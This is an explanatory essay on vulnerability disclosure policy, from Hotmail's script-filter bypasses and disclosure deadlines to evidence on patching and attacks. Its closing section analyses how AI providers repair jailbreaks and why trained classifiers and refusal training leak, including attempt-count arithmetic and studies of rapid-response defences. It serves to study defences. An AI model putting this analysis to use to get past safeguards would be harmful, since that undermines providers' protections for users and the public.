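The August 1999 and May 2003 flaws were both failures to check a request. Linux Today quotes a report that Hotmail had accepted users as valid without checking which page had sent them. Sohn said of the 2003 flaw, "We didn't validate the input." A programmer repairs such a flaw by adding a check at the point where the server grants the request. If the check is whether the user is allowed to have what they requested, an attacker gains nothing by rewording the request. The same check may still be missing elsewhere, and Microsoft left out such checks more than once.

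Cervenka, Grossman and Finjan all had to get past Hotmail's filter. Hotmail accepted messages written in HTML, the language of web pages, which can carry scripts as well as pictures and formatting. The filter had to find and disable anything in a message that the recipient's browser would run. Browsers accept badly written HTML and there are many ways to write a script, so an attacker needed only one form that the filter would let through and the browser would run.

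Microsoft's first fix in 1998 was crude. Systems administrator Jonathan Zdziarski noticed that Hotmail was replacing the tag that opens a script with one that opens a comment, so browsers would ignore the script. Cervenka soon got around this by putting a script inside an image tag. Hotmail told the Dutch computer magazine Computable that it wasn't surprised, because it had known the quick fix was only partial.

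People found more holes after the broader fix. In September 1999 the Bulgarian consultant Georgi Guninski described in *Hotmail security vulnerability* how he got past the filter using the tag that sets a page's style. Nine days later, he announced a different way through in *Yet another major Hotmail security hole* (1999). In May 2000 Bennett Haselton showed that Hotmail filtered messages but not HTML attachments, according to InternetNews' *Free E-mail Sites Battle Security Holes*.

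Grossman's first attack, in August 2001, took three lines of code. It used a tag that normally loads a style sheet, a file that sets fonts and layout, to load a script instead. Microsoft blocked it, and Grossman got through again with a single line. He reported that privately too, and Microsoft promptly closed the second hole. HITB's *Hotmail hacked yet again* (2001) reproduces an article in which Grossman said he could break in a third time given eight hours. He had just started a security company, which gave him a reason to sound formidable, and he doesn't seem to have tested the claim. But Microsoft had taken up to 12 hours to close the first hole, so if Grossman was right, one person could find holes about as fast as the company could repair them.

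Soon afterward, on September 10, Bart van Arnhem of the Netherlands published another flaw, which let an attacker hide a script in the "From" line of a message. HITB's *New Hotmail Hack Evades Filters* (2001) explains that the script ran as soon as the victim looked at the inbox, without opening any message. Hotmail seemed to be filtering the subject line but not the sender's address. Two weeks later, CERT/CC said in *Web-based email services filtering systems vulnerable to malicous script execution* (2001) that it knew of no practical solution, and advised users to turn off scripts in their browsers.

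In December 2001, FozZy found that an attacker could exploit the 1998 repair by ending the comment early (*Security holes in Hotmail, Yahoo, and other webmails*, 2001). The filter still treated the rest of the message as a comment and did not inspect it, while the browser treated it as live. FozZy reported this privately to Microsoft, which fixed it within a week, and then published. Three months later, FozZy took 15 minutes to find another string that switched off the new filter. Anyone who had read the earlier post could have looked in the same place during those months, so publishing after the fix was less safe than it seemed. Microsoft's next repair took two days, and FozZy thought it was much stronger.

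The hole Finjan found in 2003 depended on a few extra dashes in front of a tag. In 2004 the company found two more, one again involving comments and the other a malformed tag. Ivgi reported in *Hotmail Cross-Site Scripting Vulnerability #1* (2004) and *Hotmail Cross Site Scripting Vulnerability #2* (2004) that Microsoft had heard about both on September 8 and had fixed them by the time Finjan published in mid-October.

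Microsoft could instead have designed the filter to let through a short list of formatting known to be harmless and remove everything else. A new way of writing a script would then usually have failed, because it would not have been on the list. But some innocent newsletters would have lost their layout.

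## How did security researchers come to give vendors time before publishing?

When Root Core posted its Hotmail instructions to Bugtraq in August 2001, the custom of publishing flaws openly was about eight years old. Before that, people who found a flaw usually told the vendor in private. After 1988 many told CERT/CC, which checked the report, passed it on and published the details only when a fix was ready. Schneier (2001) wrote in *Crypto-Gram* that CERT/CC would wait as long as the vendor did, so the vendor had no reason to hurry, and many flaws stayed open for years. He also wrote that some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to publish, or smeared those who had mentioned a flaw without giving details.

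Full disclosure grew out of that frustration. Its supporters wanted to make vendors act. They also pointed out that attackers had sometimes shared a flaw for months or years before the vendor heard of it, and in those cases secrecy only kept the people at risk from finding out. Schneier also wanted researchers to publish working code, because a vendor can deny a vague report or call a technical one theoretical, and because other people need the code to check that the patch works. Code didn't always end the denials, though. Microsoft called the Hotmail flaw extremely difficult to exploit when Root Core's scanner was already circulating.

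Schneier explained the disagreement with a graph of danger over time. The line stays near zero while nobody knows about the flaw. It rises when someone finds the flaw, again as word spreads, and further when someone announces it. The line jumps by orders of magnitude when someone writes a program that lets unskilled people use the flaw. A patch brings the danger down, but never to zero, because many people don't install patches. Schneier called the area under the line the window of exposure, and both sides wanted to make it small.

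Keeping a flaw secret lowers the daily danger, but publishing it may shorten the time the danger lasts. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a secret flaw carries a danger of 1 per day and a published one a danger of 20. If the vendor takes 300 days to fix the secret flaw, the total danger is 300. If publication gets the flaw fixed in 10 days, the total is 200, so publishing is better. But if the vendor would have fixed the secret flaw in 30 days anyway, secrecy would have kept the total to 30. The case for full disclosure is therefore much stronger when a vendor ignores reports of flaws than when it responds to them.

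### Culp's essay and the replies

In the year to October 2001, the worms Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda spread across the internet. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) put part of the blame on security researchers. Scott Culp managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, which handled reports of flaws. He wrote that every worm used a flaw for which someone had published step-by-step instructions. Some reused the published code and file names.

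Culp then answered the arguments for full disclosure. He argued that administrators can protect a network without knowing how an attack works, just as people can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. He also argued that publishing exploits doesn't get users to install patches, since vendors had released patches for these flaws as much as a year before the worms and few people had applied them. Finally, he argued that vendors would stop being open about flaws if doing so always led to attacks.

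Culp wanted researchers to tell the vendor about a flaw, work with it on the patch, and then publish which products had the flaw, what damage it could do and how users could protect themselves. He wanted them to leave out the instructions for the attack. In an interview with Lemos (2001), in *Security woes*, he said that Microsoft wanted self-restraint, not laws against publishing exploits. He expected this to reduce attacks but not to end worms.

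The worms are good evidence that published exploits help attackers. They are little help in judging the effects of publishing before a fix, because Culp himself said that the fixes already existed and people hadn't installed them. Hotmail didn't have the problem of uninstalled fixes, since Microsoft's repair reached every account at once.

Culp had compared publishing exploits to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema. Levy (2001), who had moderated Bugtraq for years, replied that Culp had "entirely missed the fact that the movie house is on fire". Schneier likewise answered that programmers create the flaws, which exist whether or not anyone publishes them. Neither version of the comparison quite fits, because publishing an exploit teaches people how to carry out an attack, while shouting "fire" doesn't teach anyone to start one. eWeek's editorial *Killing the Messenger* likened Microsoft to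 someone who blames others for their own mistake.

Schneier also objected, more practically, that Culp hadn't promised to fix reported flaws quickly. To show what secrecy does, he described a flaw that the researcher Niels Ferguson had found in Intel's system for protecting digital video. Ferguson withheld the details because he feared prosecution under US copyright law. Intel called the break theoretical, and without the details, a customer deciding whether to buy the system could only choose whom to trust.

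The Register's *MS says stop discussing hack exploits* (2001) agreed with Culp that nobody should publish exploit code. But it argued that researchers should keep discussing the details, which can help people protect themselves before a patch comes out.

The two sides agreed on more than it seemed. Schneier also thought it irresponsible, and possibly criminal, to hand out easy-to-use attack tools. He opposed publishing flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control, if they were hard to fix and could cause serious harm. He wanted researchers to tell the vendor first, set a publication date a few weeks away and keep to it. He and Culp still disagreed about what to do if the vendor never produced a patch. Culp set no limit on how long the finder should wait for one, while Schneier would have published on the date he had set.

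### Setting a deadline

Two deadlines of this kind were already in use when Culp wrote. The pseudonymous researcher Rain Forest Puppy had published one, RFPolicy, in 2000. It gave a vendor five working days to answer a report but set no time limit for a repair. If the vendor didn't answer, the finder could publish. If it answered and stayed in touch, the two sides agreed on a date.

After years of waiting for vendors to fix flaws, CERT/CC set a deadline. In *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Hernan (2000) announced on Bugtraq that from October 9, 2000, the group would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch. Government Technology reported that it would still withhold exploits. Paying subscribers got the information immediately, and Schneier warned that such groups of insiders cause problems of their own.

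CERT/CC still gives vendors 45 days, and its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* repeats Hernan's wording almost exactly. The group thinks 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet, and that a shorter limit wouldn't realistically help. It will probably publish sooner if attackers are using the flaw or the threat is especially serious, and later if the repair means changing a standard or the core of an operating system. It also argues that if no responsible body published flaws, the people who find them would feel they had to do it themselves to force a repair.

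Root Core could have used either policy. If it had reported the Hotmail flaw on Saturday, August 18, 2001, and heard nothing, RFPolicy would have let it publish after Friday, August 24. CERT/CC would normally have published on October 2. Judging by its response to Grossman that August, Microsoft would probably have closed the hole long before then.

Christey and Wysopal (2002), in *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, tried to combine both kinds of limit in one procedure for everybody. They submitted it as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet. A vendor would have to acknowledge a report within 7 days, should respond properly within 10, and should try to fix the flaw within 30. It could then ask the finder to wait up to another 30 days, while customers installed the patch, before publishing details that would help attackers.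 Finders should allow more time to a vendor acting in good faith. If the vendor did nothing, the finder should bring in a coordinator, such as CERT/CC, and announce the flaw with its help.

Much of the draft was about vendors' duties. They had to accept reports from non-customers, and an automatic reply should give a date, at most ten days away, by which a person would follow up. Danka, who said Microsoft sent only automatic replies about the Passport flaw in 2003, could have gone to a coordinator well before publishing on day 25. Vendors were also supposed to look for similar mistakes elsewhere in the product, since other people would otherwise keep finding them one by one, as happened with Hotmail's filter.

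Georgi Guninski, who had twice got past that filter, objected in *Responsibility RFC* to giving vendors extra time. He predicted that vendors would use the rules to brand people who found flaws as irresponsible and to distract attention from their own bad software. He pointed to a recent case in which Microsoft had denied any flaw in its compiler, while security experts in the press called the people who announced it irresponsible. He also thought it illogical to call someone irresponsible for disclosing a bug but not for selling badly tested software.

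In *it's all about timing*, Christey (2002) replied to critics on Bugtraq that finders could publish if a vendor was unresponsive. He admitted that nobody had good statistics on how long repairs took, so the 30 days were partly a guess. Later the same day, on another mailing list, he conceded that his draft with Wysopal had no rule for flaws attackers were already using, and called this an oversight. The draft expired in October 2002 without a second version.

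### Project Zero's 90 days

In 2014, Google started Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Project Zero (2019) explains that Google's researchers had let vendors set the timetable for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. The team therefore gave vendors 90 days and then published the flaws, whether or not the vendor had fixed them. Willis (2020) added that the team regularly found flaws that attackers were already exploiting.

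Google (2015) called 90 days a middle-of-the-road choice when it applied that disclosure deadline to the whole company. The Zero Day Initiative, then run by HP, had already cut its own limit from 180 days to 120, according to eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*. Microsoft objected that faster is not always better.

Project Zero added exceptions over the years. Vendors had 7 days to fix a flaw that attackers were already using. From 2015, a vendor could get 14 extra days if it committed to releasing a fix in that time. From 2021, the team waited 30 days after a timely fix before publishing the details, so that users could install the fix. If a vendor refused to fix something, the team treated it as an ordinary bug and made the report public.

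| Policy | Time to reply | Time before publication | Exceptions | If the vendor does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFPolicy, 2000 | 5 working days | By agreement | None fixed | The finder may publish after 5 working days |
| CERT/CC, since 2000 | None set | 45 days | Sooner for flaws under attack, later for hard changes such as a new standard | CERT/CC publishes on day 45 |
| Christey and Wysopal, 2002 draft | 7 days to acknowledge, 10 to respond | 30 days to fix, then up to 30 more without details | More time for a vendor acting in good faith | The finder announces the flaw with a coordinator |
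| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | None set | 90 days, or 30 days after a timely fix | 7 days for flaws under attack, 14 extra days for a fix that is nearly ready | Project Zero publishes on day 90 |

By July 2025, Project Zero had published 95 of 2,131 flaws without a patch. Since it began offering the extra 14 days, vendors had missed the 90-day deadline on 298 flaws and fixed 238 of them within those 14 days. Vendors apparently plan their work around the deadline, although some of those fixes might have arrived at the same time without one. The team had made larger exceptions in ten cases. The longest was 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in computer processors.

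Project Zero argues that publishing these few unfixed flaws barely helps attackers. Its reports usually cover only one of several flaws that an attacker would need to combine, and anyone able to supply the others could probably have carried out the attack without the report. Root Core, by contrast, released instructions and a scanner that together made a complete attack.

### Embargoes in 2026

A deadline of 45 or 90 days makes sense only if the flaw has a fair chance of staying secret that long. In 2026, some maintainers of open-source software began to doubt that flaws would stay secret. On April 28, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, wrote to the oss-security mailing list about flaws found with large language models (LLMs). Stanley was tempted to assume that others could easily find the same flaws, and to stop handling them under embargo.

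The next day, Stanley (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that when projects with a 90-day limit handled the flood of reports in private, accidents broke embargoes early. Overworked developers were putting embargoed reports into public LLM services to get help with them. If the reports were public from the start, many more people could help fix the flaws.

Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography in Red Hat's version of Linux, said that independent groups using LLMs were reporting the same flaw while the first report was still under embargo. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bachmeyer, 2026) concluded that maintainers should treat any flaw found with a public LLM as already public, refuse an embargo, and repair the flaw in the open, because working in secret can delay the patch.

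A participant posting as ROI AI replied that publishing reports puts maintainers under time pressure and helps attackers. ROI AI had sent about a dozen reports to one project, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. Bachmeyer answered that many maintainers no longer reply to invalid reports written with AI, so their silence proved little. Some of Stanley's colleagues also defended embargoes. They said that LLM searches are slow and expensive, and that someone with enough time and money can find any flaw. They also thought new data took about six months to reach a public model, longer than the embargo.

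Lang's duplicates are good evidence that some flaws no longer stay secret for the length of an embargo, though they don't show how often this happens. Bachmeyer's conclusion goes too far, because a flaw that three groups of researchers have found is not public in the way that Root Core's instructions were. Publishing it would also reveal it to everyone who hadn't looked for it, including the novices Culp worried about. The argument about delay is stronger, because an embargo that slows the repair gives more time to any attacker who already knows about the flaw. Stanley kept the embargoes for the time being but continued to advise colleagues to avoid them unless necessary.

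Project Zero changed its rules on November 13, 2026. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that the team would no longer wait 30 days after a fix to publish the details. Attackers can use LLMs to work out almost immediately what a patch repairs, so withholding the details mostly gives users a false sense of secrecy. The team was also finding several flaws a week in products where it had once found a few a year, and could hardly negotiate over each one.

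Project Zero now publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not there is a fix. *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the period will drop to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. KIberblick's *Project Zero kürzt Fristen auf bis zu 30 Tage* (2026) notes that minor flaws get the same deadline as critical ones. The remaining exceptions are flaws under attack, which still have a 7-day deadline; flaws that someone else has already published; and flaws whose vendors ask for publication.

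For now, the change gives some users more time to install a patch before the flaw's details come out, and others less. In an example from Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a flaw that the vendor fixed on day 47 became public on day 77 under the old rule, and one fixed on day 83 became public on day 113. Both would now become public on day 90, so users would have 43 days to install the first patch but only 7 to install the second.

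Anthropic, which also reports flaws in other organisations' software, shortened its deadline three days after Project Zero's announcement. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reduces it from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. CERT/CC's 45-day deadline, once half of Project Zero's, will be longer than Project Zero's from 2028.

Vendors will have to work much faster to meet a 30-day limit. On November 3, *Reporting Transparency*, a public list of reports from Google's Project Zero, included 57 from 2026 that vendors had dealt with. Vendors dealt with 54 of them within 90 days, but only 36 within 60 days and 19 within 30. At that pace, two-thirds of these flaws would have become public before the fix under a 30-day limit. Vendors who work to the deadline may speed up when it gets shorter, but Google itself has been slow. Six more flaws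 had passed their 90 days without a fix, and five of those were in Google's own Android software or Pixel phones.

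## What does publication do to patching and to attacks?

People who set short deadlines assume that publicity, or the threat of it, gets flaws fixed sooner, and that the time saved is worth any extra attacks. Researchers have tried to measure both effects since the early 2000s. Most find that publication brings more attacks, but their estimates of the increase range from a few percent to a factor of 100,000.

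### A simple model of harm

The size of the increase matters a great deal. In the invented figures from the discussion of Schneier's graph, a secret flaw does 1 unit of harm a day and a public one does 20. If the vendor would take 60 days to fix the flaw after a private report but only 3 days after publication, waiting and publishing at once would both lead to 60 units of harm (60 days at 1, or 3 days at 20). Different repair times could make either choice better.

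| Days to a fix after a private report | Days to a fix after publication | Harm if the finder waits | Harm if the finder publishes at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 60 |
| 60 | 3 | 60 | 60 |
| 180 | 3 | 180 | 60 |
| 60 | 20 | 60 | 400 |

Publishing at once is better only if it cuts the repair time by a larger factor than it raises the daily harm. In the last row, the vendor fixes the flaw three times as fast, but the daily harm is 20 times as high until then.

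Setting a deadline can work better than either waiting or publishing at once. If the vendor in the second row learns that the finder will publish on day 30, and finishes the fix by then, the total is 30 units. But if the vendor misses the deadline and needs another 3 days, the total is 90, which is worse than under either of the other policies.

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, analysed a fuller model, in which a public body decides how long to keep a flaw secret and the vendor decides when to release the patch. They concluded that neither permanent secrecy nor instant publication was best, and that the public body should shorten the secret period to make the vendor release the patch sooner. Their conclusion depends on assumptions about how vendors behave, which still need to be checked against data.

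The figure of 1 unit of harm a day for a secret flaw is an average, because the finder usually can't tell whether attackers already have it. For example, there may be a 10% chance that they have it and are doing 10 units of harm a day, and a 90% chance that nobody else knows about it. If the finder learns that attackers are using the flaw, the figure rises to 10. Publishing is then better if it cuts the repair time by more than half, which helps to explain why Project Zero allows only 7 days for flaws that attackers are already using.

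### Do vendors patch faster?

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch a flaw, and that instant disclosure brought the patch almost 29 days sooner. Vendors patched severe flaws faster, and open-source developers patched faster than closed-source vendors. Vendors were slower to patch flaws that CERT/CC hadn't handled, perhaps because CERT/CC knew whom to contact. That explanation would fit the Hotmail cases, where several reports got only an automatic reply.

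The estimates support the claim that publicity speeds up patching, but they don't justify instant publication if a public flaw really is 20 times as dangerous as a secret one. Suppose the 137% is the increase in the chance of a patch on any given day, and that this chance stays constant. A repair that would have taken 60 days then takes about 25 after publication. If each day of a secret flaw counts as one unit of expected harm, waiting leads to 60 units and publishing leads to about 500. Publishing would be better only if it made the flaw less than 2.4 times as dangerous per day.

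The 29-day figure leads to a similar conclusion. Getting the patch 29 days sooner saves 29 units, while every day the flaw is public and unfixed adds 19, so the patch has to arrive within about a day and a half of publication. Microsoft sometimes managed that with Hotmail, but it would be very quick for a program that has to run on millions of different computers.

Averages also hide the vendors that ignore private reports for years, and with those vendors publishing at once can still be better.

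A further difficulty is that finders choose which flaws to publish. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues released data on flaws from 2001 to 2003 with a later version of their study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) plotted the data, which showed that published flaws stayed unpatched longer than flaws only the vendor knew about. One possible explanation, according to the post, is that people tend to report the most severe flaws privately and vendors fix those first.

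The post then adjusts for severity and concludes that private reports get patches about 35% later. But the calculation seems to have the direction backwards. In this kind of model, a positive coefficient means the patch comes sooner, and the coefficient for private reports is positive on average. The model also explains little of the variation in patch times.

So the same records can support opposite conclusions, depending on how someone adjusts them. Cases like the Hotmail hole of August 1999, where the vendor had already heard about the flaw in private, may be better evidence that publicity speeds up repairs, but we can't use them to estimate how much faster an average vendor would be.

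### Do attackers attack more?

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used 14 honeypots running Windows, Linux, Solaris and OpenBSD. Honeypots are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so attacks on them are easy to spot. The researchers searched traffic recorded during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003 for attacks on 328 flaws chosen at random from a public database. Some of the flaws were still secret when the attacks arrived.

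They first compared changes in the number of attacks between periods for secret, published and patched flaws. Publishing a flaw without a patch added 0.74 attacks per computer per day. Releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public removed 0.48 attacks. Releasing a patch for a secret flaw, which also made the flaw public, added 0.25, though that increase could be due to chance.

The 0.74 figure is fragile. Attackers used only 44 of the 328 flaws, so a few popular targets could change the average substantially. Three of the eight comparisons between periods account for nearly all of the 0.74, and the other five average about zero. When the researchers allowed for fixed differences between individual flaws, publication added only 0.11 attacks a day.

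They also tried a model that accounted for how long a flaw had been public. In one simulated example, publication raised attacks from about 5 a day to about 5.2. In another, a published flaw was still getting about 35 attacks a day almost a year later. The honeypots had recorded fewer than one attack a day on average, so these simulations are of little use for estimating the size of the effect, but all three methods point to an increase.

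Patches seem to help attackers as well as users. The first attack came an average of 40 days after publication when there was no patch, but only 16 days when the vendor published the flaw and the patch together.

More attacks don't necessarily mean more harm. Arora and colleagues write the expected number of successful attacks as *kn*(1 − *θ*), where *k* is the number of attacks, *n* is the share of computers that have the flaw, and *θ* is the share of those that have the patch. If attackers make 1,000 attempts and 30% of computers have the flaw, the expected number of successes is 150 when half of those computers have the patch and 30 when 90% do. The honeypots measured attempts, and the researchers had no data on successful attacks or losses.

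Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, found a far larger increase. They worked at Symantec, an antivirus company with records of the program files downloaded on 11 million Windows computers. They checked when files that Symantec had linked to known flaws first appeared in those records. If a file appeared before anyone had published the flaw, attackers had probably been using the flaw in secret.

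"Before We Knew It" (Bilge and Dumitraș, 2012) identified 18 flaws from 2008 to 2011 that were attacked before they were made public, including 11 that weren't previously known to have been. These early attacks lasted 312 days on average, and the longest lasted 30 months. For 15 of the 18 flaws, they reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers studied. After publication, the number of attacks grew by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

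Several problems with Bilge and Dumitras's study count against putting its upper figure into the model. They counted downloads before publication and antivirus detections afterwards, so part of the jump may come from the change of method. Vendors also often release a patch on the day of publication or soon after, and the study did not separate out flaws that became public before a fix. The method missed 24 flaws that Symantec's analysts had listed, partly because it couldn't detect attacks through websites. Still, even a tenfold increase would be well above the 2.4-fold increase at which publication stops being worthwhile, based on the estimate of patching speed.

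Publication also changes who gets hurt. Most of the secret attacks hit a small number of targets, while those after publication reached many more people. Publication may give people already under secret attack their first chance to find out and respond, but it makes everyone else less safe until they have the patch. A single total of harm doesn't show this difference, and people may reasonably disagree about how to weigh one group against the other.

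*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared full disclosure of security flaws with limited disclosure. Fully disclosed flaws had a higher risk of a first attack, and attacks on them spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. A Temple University course summary of the study adds that the total number of attacks was about the same. Under full disclosure, attackers started earlier and the flaw stopped being useful to them sooner.

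This is consistent with Bilge and Dumitras, who compared attacks before and after publication. Full disclosure can still be harmful, because the same number of attacks can do more harm if they come earlier. If the patch comes out on day 20, no computers will have it during an attack on day 5, but many may have it by day 50.

The time between publication and the first attacks varies a lot. Of the flaws that Bilge and Dumitras found in use against people's computers, attackers began using 42% within 30 days of publication. Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC* reports that honeypots caught attacks on a product from the network security company Fortinet within six days of a proof of concept's release. Both findings are from before attackers could use today's LLMs, so a finder who publishes now probably can't count on a week passing before the first attacks.

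### How often does someone else find the same flaw?

Waiting to publish is safe only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime, or if anyone who does reports it. The news release *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017) describes a study by the research organisation RAND of more than 200 flaws that had been unknown to the vendors. The data came from a private collection that outsiders rarely see. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands Of Nights* estimates that a flaw stayed out of public view for 6.9 years on average, and that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of a collection in a year.

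In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) got a much higher figure. They studied more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android and other widely used software, and estimated that more than one person independently found 15% to 20% of them within a year. For Android, the figure was about 20% within 90 days.

RAND could count a rediscovery only if it became public, so its total left out anyone who found the same flaw and kept quiet. Herr and colleagues studied products that many people were searching for flaws, often for a reward, so duplicates were more likely. Neither estimate shows how often the second finder was an attacker.

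The difference between these rediscovery rates is large enough to change the decision. Suppose a vendor takes 90 days to fix a flaw after a private report or 3 days after publication, and publishing causes 60 units of harm, as before. This time, assume that a secret flaw does no harm unless an attacker rediscovers it, and that an attacker who does so causes 10 units of harm a day for half of the 90 days, on average. At RAND's rate, which is 1.4% over 90 days, waiting causes about 6 units of expected harm, so it is better than publishing. At the Android rate of 20%, waiting causes 90 units, so publishing is better.

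That calculation treats everyone who rediscovers the flaw as an attacker, which is too pessimistic. If only a quarter of them are, the expected harm from waiting at the Android rate falls to about 23 units, and waiting is again the better choice. The duplicate reports that Lang described in 2026 suggest that rediscovery is now more common, at least for flaws that LLMs can find, but those reports came from people alerting the maintainers, not from attackers.

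A low rate of rediscovery would also weaken the case for publishing a flaw at any time. If nobody else would have found the flaw, fixing it prevents few attacks, and announcing it may cause some. Arora and colleagues cite an argument by Eric Rescorla, who found little evidence that looking for flaws makes software much better and thought the benefits of disclosure didn't outweigh its drawbacks. The question is far from settled, because other researchers have found that software does get more secure as people find and fix its flaws.

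### Installed software and hosted services

Most of this evidence is about software that people install on their own machines. The patching data and honeypot recordings are also more than 20 years old, and automatic updates have spread since then. None of these studies estimates the effects separately for hosted services such as Hotmail, which would be hard for outsiders to do because the operator has the records of who attacked whom.

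When the operator of a hosted service closes the hole, *θ* in the formula for successful attacks goes from 0 to 1 immediately. The harm from publication therefore ends with the repair unless attackers find a variant, and an operator who makes the repair quickly can keep that harm small.

Publishing Danka's Passport flaw at once might have been better. Danka waited 25 days while Microsoft did nothing, and the flaw was then public for perhaps three and a half hours. If a flaw causes 1 unit of harm a day while secret and 20 while public, the total is about 28 units. If Danka had published on the first day and Microsoft had reacted as quickly, the total would have been about 3.

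Grossman and Finjan, by contrast, reported flaws to Microsoft privately, and Microsoft fixed them within a day, so waiting caused at most 1 unit of harm. If they had published and the repair had still taken a full day, the harm would have been 20 units.

A finder can't know beforehand how the company will respond, but waiting to find out usually does little harm. On these invented numbers, giving the company a week adds 7 units of harm if it ignores the report and prevents up to 19 if it fixes the flaw within a day. If attackers are already using the flaw and doing 10 units of harm a day, as the hijackers may have been with Passport, the same week adds 70.

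## How does a provider fix a jailbreak, and does the fix last?

The Hotmail calculations were based on the assumption that the harm stopped when Microsoft fixed the flaw. The provider of a hosted AI model can also deploy a fix to every user at once, but this usually lowers the chance that a jailbreak works without eliminating it. The harm from publishing a jailbreak therefore depends on how fast the provider can lower the jailbreak's success rate and whether the rate stays low.

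### Why a trained safeguard leaks

A correct ownership check would have stopped the Root Core attack every time. No provider can write such a check for a jailbreak, because there is no record of which requests are harmful like a mail server's record of who owns each message. Instead, a classifier estimates whether text is harmful and blocks text that scores above a threshold. It learns from examples, and people can phrase a request in far more ways than any set of examples covers, so some harmful requests will score too low to be blocked. Lowering the threshold catches more of them but also blocks more harmless requests. Refusal training also relies on examples, and a model may refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next.

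Suppose a jailbreak works on half of all attempts and a repair cuts this to 1%. An attacker who needed 2 attempts on average now needs 100. That will put off most people who type their requests by hand, but a program that makes 100 attempts still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the provider bans each account after 10 attempts, the chance of success per account is just under 10%, and the attacker will use up about ten accounts for each success. These figures hold only if every attempt has the same chance of success, but a real jailbreak may work every time on one question and never on another.

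Providers can sometimes fix a flaw completely. When Anthropic invited outsiders to attack an early version of its classifiers, one report looked like a full success. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) traced it to a mistake in the software that ran the classifiers, a kind of mistake a programmer can correct permanently.

A provider can also restrict a model to people it trusts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners. Nobody can gain access with a cleverly worded prompt, but everyone outside that group has to do without the model.

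### Bans, instructions and word filters

Banning an account is the fastest fix because the provider only has to identify the account, not change the model. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists bans among the safeguards that AI companies use. But the jailbreak still works after a ban. The banned user may open another account, and anyone else who knows the method can keep using it. Bans are therefore much more effective against a secret jailbreak than against one that thousands of people have read about.

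Bans can also affect researchers who are testing safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that searching for harmful outputs breaks providers' usage policies, so these researchers can look just like attackers. To check whether a ban worked, the provider can watch for the same pattern of requests from other accounts.

The next quickest repair is to add a warning about the new jailbreak to the standing instructions that the model receives with every request, or to put a filter in front of the model that blocks particular wording. Neither involves training a model, so a provider could probably have either running within hours.

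In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of repair and three others. They gave each defence one or more successful examples of each of six known jailbreaking methods, then measured how often new attempts succeeded, including attempts with a variant of each method that the defence hadn't seen. The targets were GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, each behind a classifier that checked requests. Because a few examples are very little to learn from, the researchers also had a language model write about 1,000 imitations for each method.

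For the word filter, a language model wrote text patterns and revised them until they matched the attacks but not a set of harmless prompts. With one example of each attack method, this cut the success of the known attacks more than 15-fold, but it did much worse against the variants, as Hotmail's filter had. Adding protective text to each user's request worked less well overall and barely improved with more imitations. Another defense showed the existing classifier the five most similar examples each time it checked a request, and held up better against variants than the word filter did.

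In tests on a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, all five defences made the models refuse harmless requests more often. The researchers considered the increase acceptable.

### Retraining a classifier

The best of the five repairs was retraining the classifier on the examples and their imitations. With one example of each method, this cut the success rate by 99.6% for the known attacks and by 93.6% for the variants. Without the imitations, 12% of all attacks succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when the classifier had the full set.

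Retraining only slightly increased the number of harmless requests the classifier refused. The measured increase may be a little too low, because the retraining used conversations from the same collection the researchers used to measure refusals.

The result for variants probably also overstates how well the repair would work against a real attacker. The researchers prepared the variants in advance, while a real attacker can keep changing a jailbreak until it works. Peng and colleagues warn that someone who knew how the repair worked might be able to design attacks around it. The models are also from 2024, so the percentages are out of date. But the finding that one example can help block many similar attacks still matters in 2026, because Anthropic's current classifiers also learn from examples written by a language model.

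Sharma and colleagues describe how Anthropic makes these classifiers. Staff write a list of rules, called a constitution, for which subjects are allowed or forbidden. A language model then writes requests and answers that fit the rules, including versions in other languages or disguised as known jailbreaks, and the classifiers train on these. If a new danger appears, staff can rewrite the rules and retrain the classifiers. In a test about chemical weapons, a model with the classifiers refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts not used in training, compared with 14% without them.

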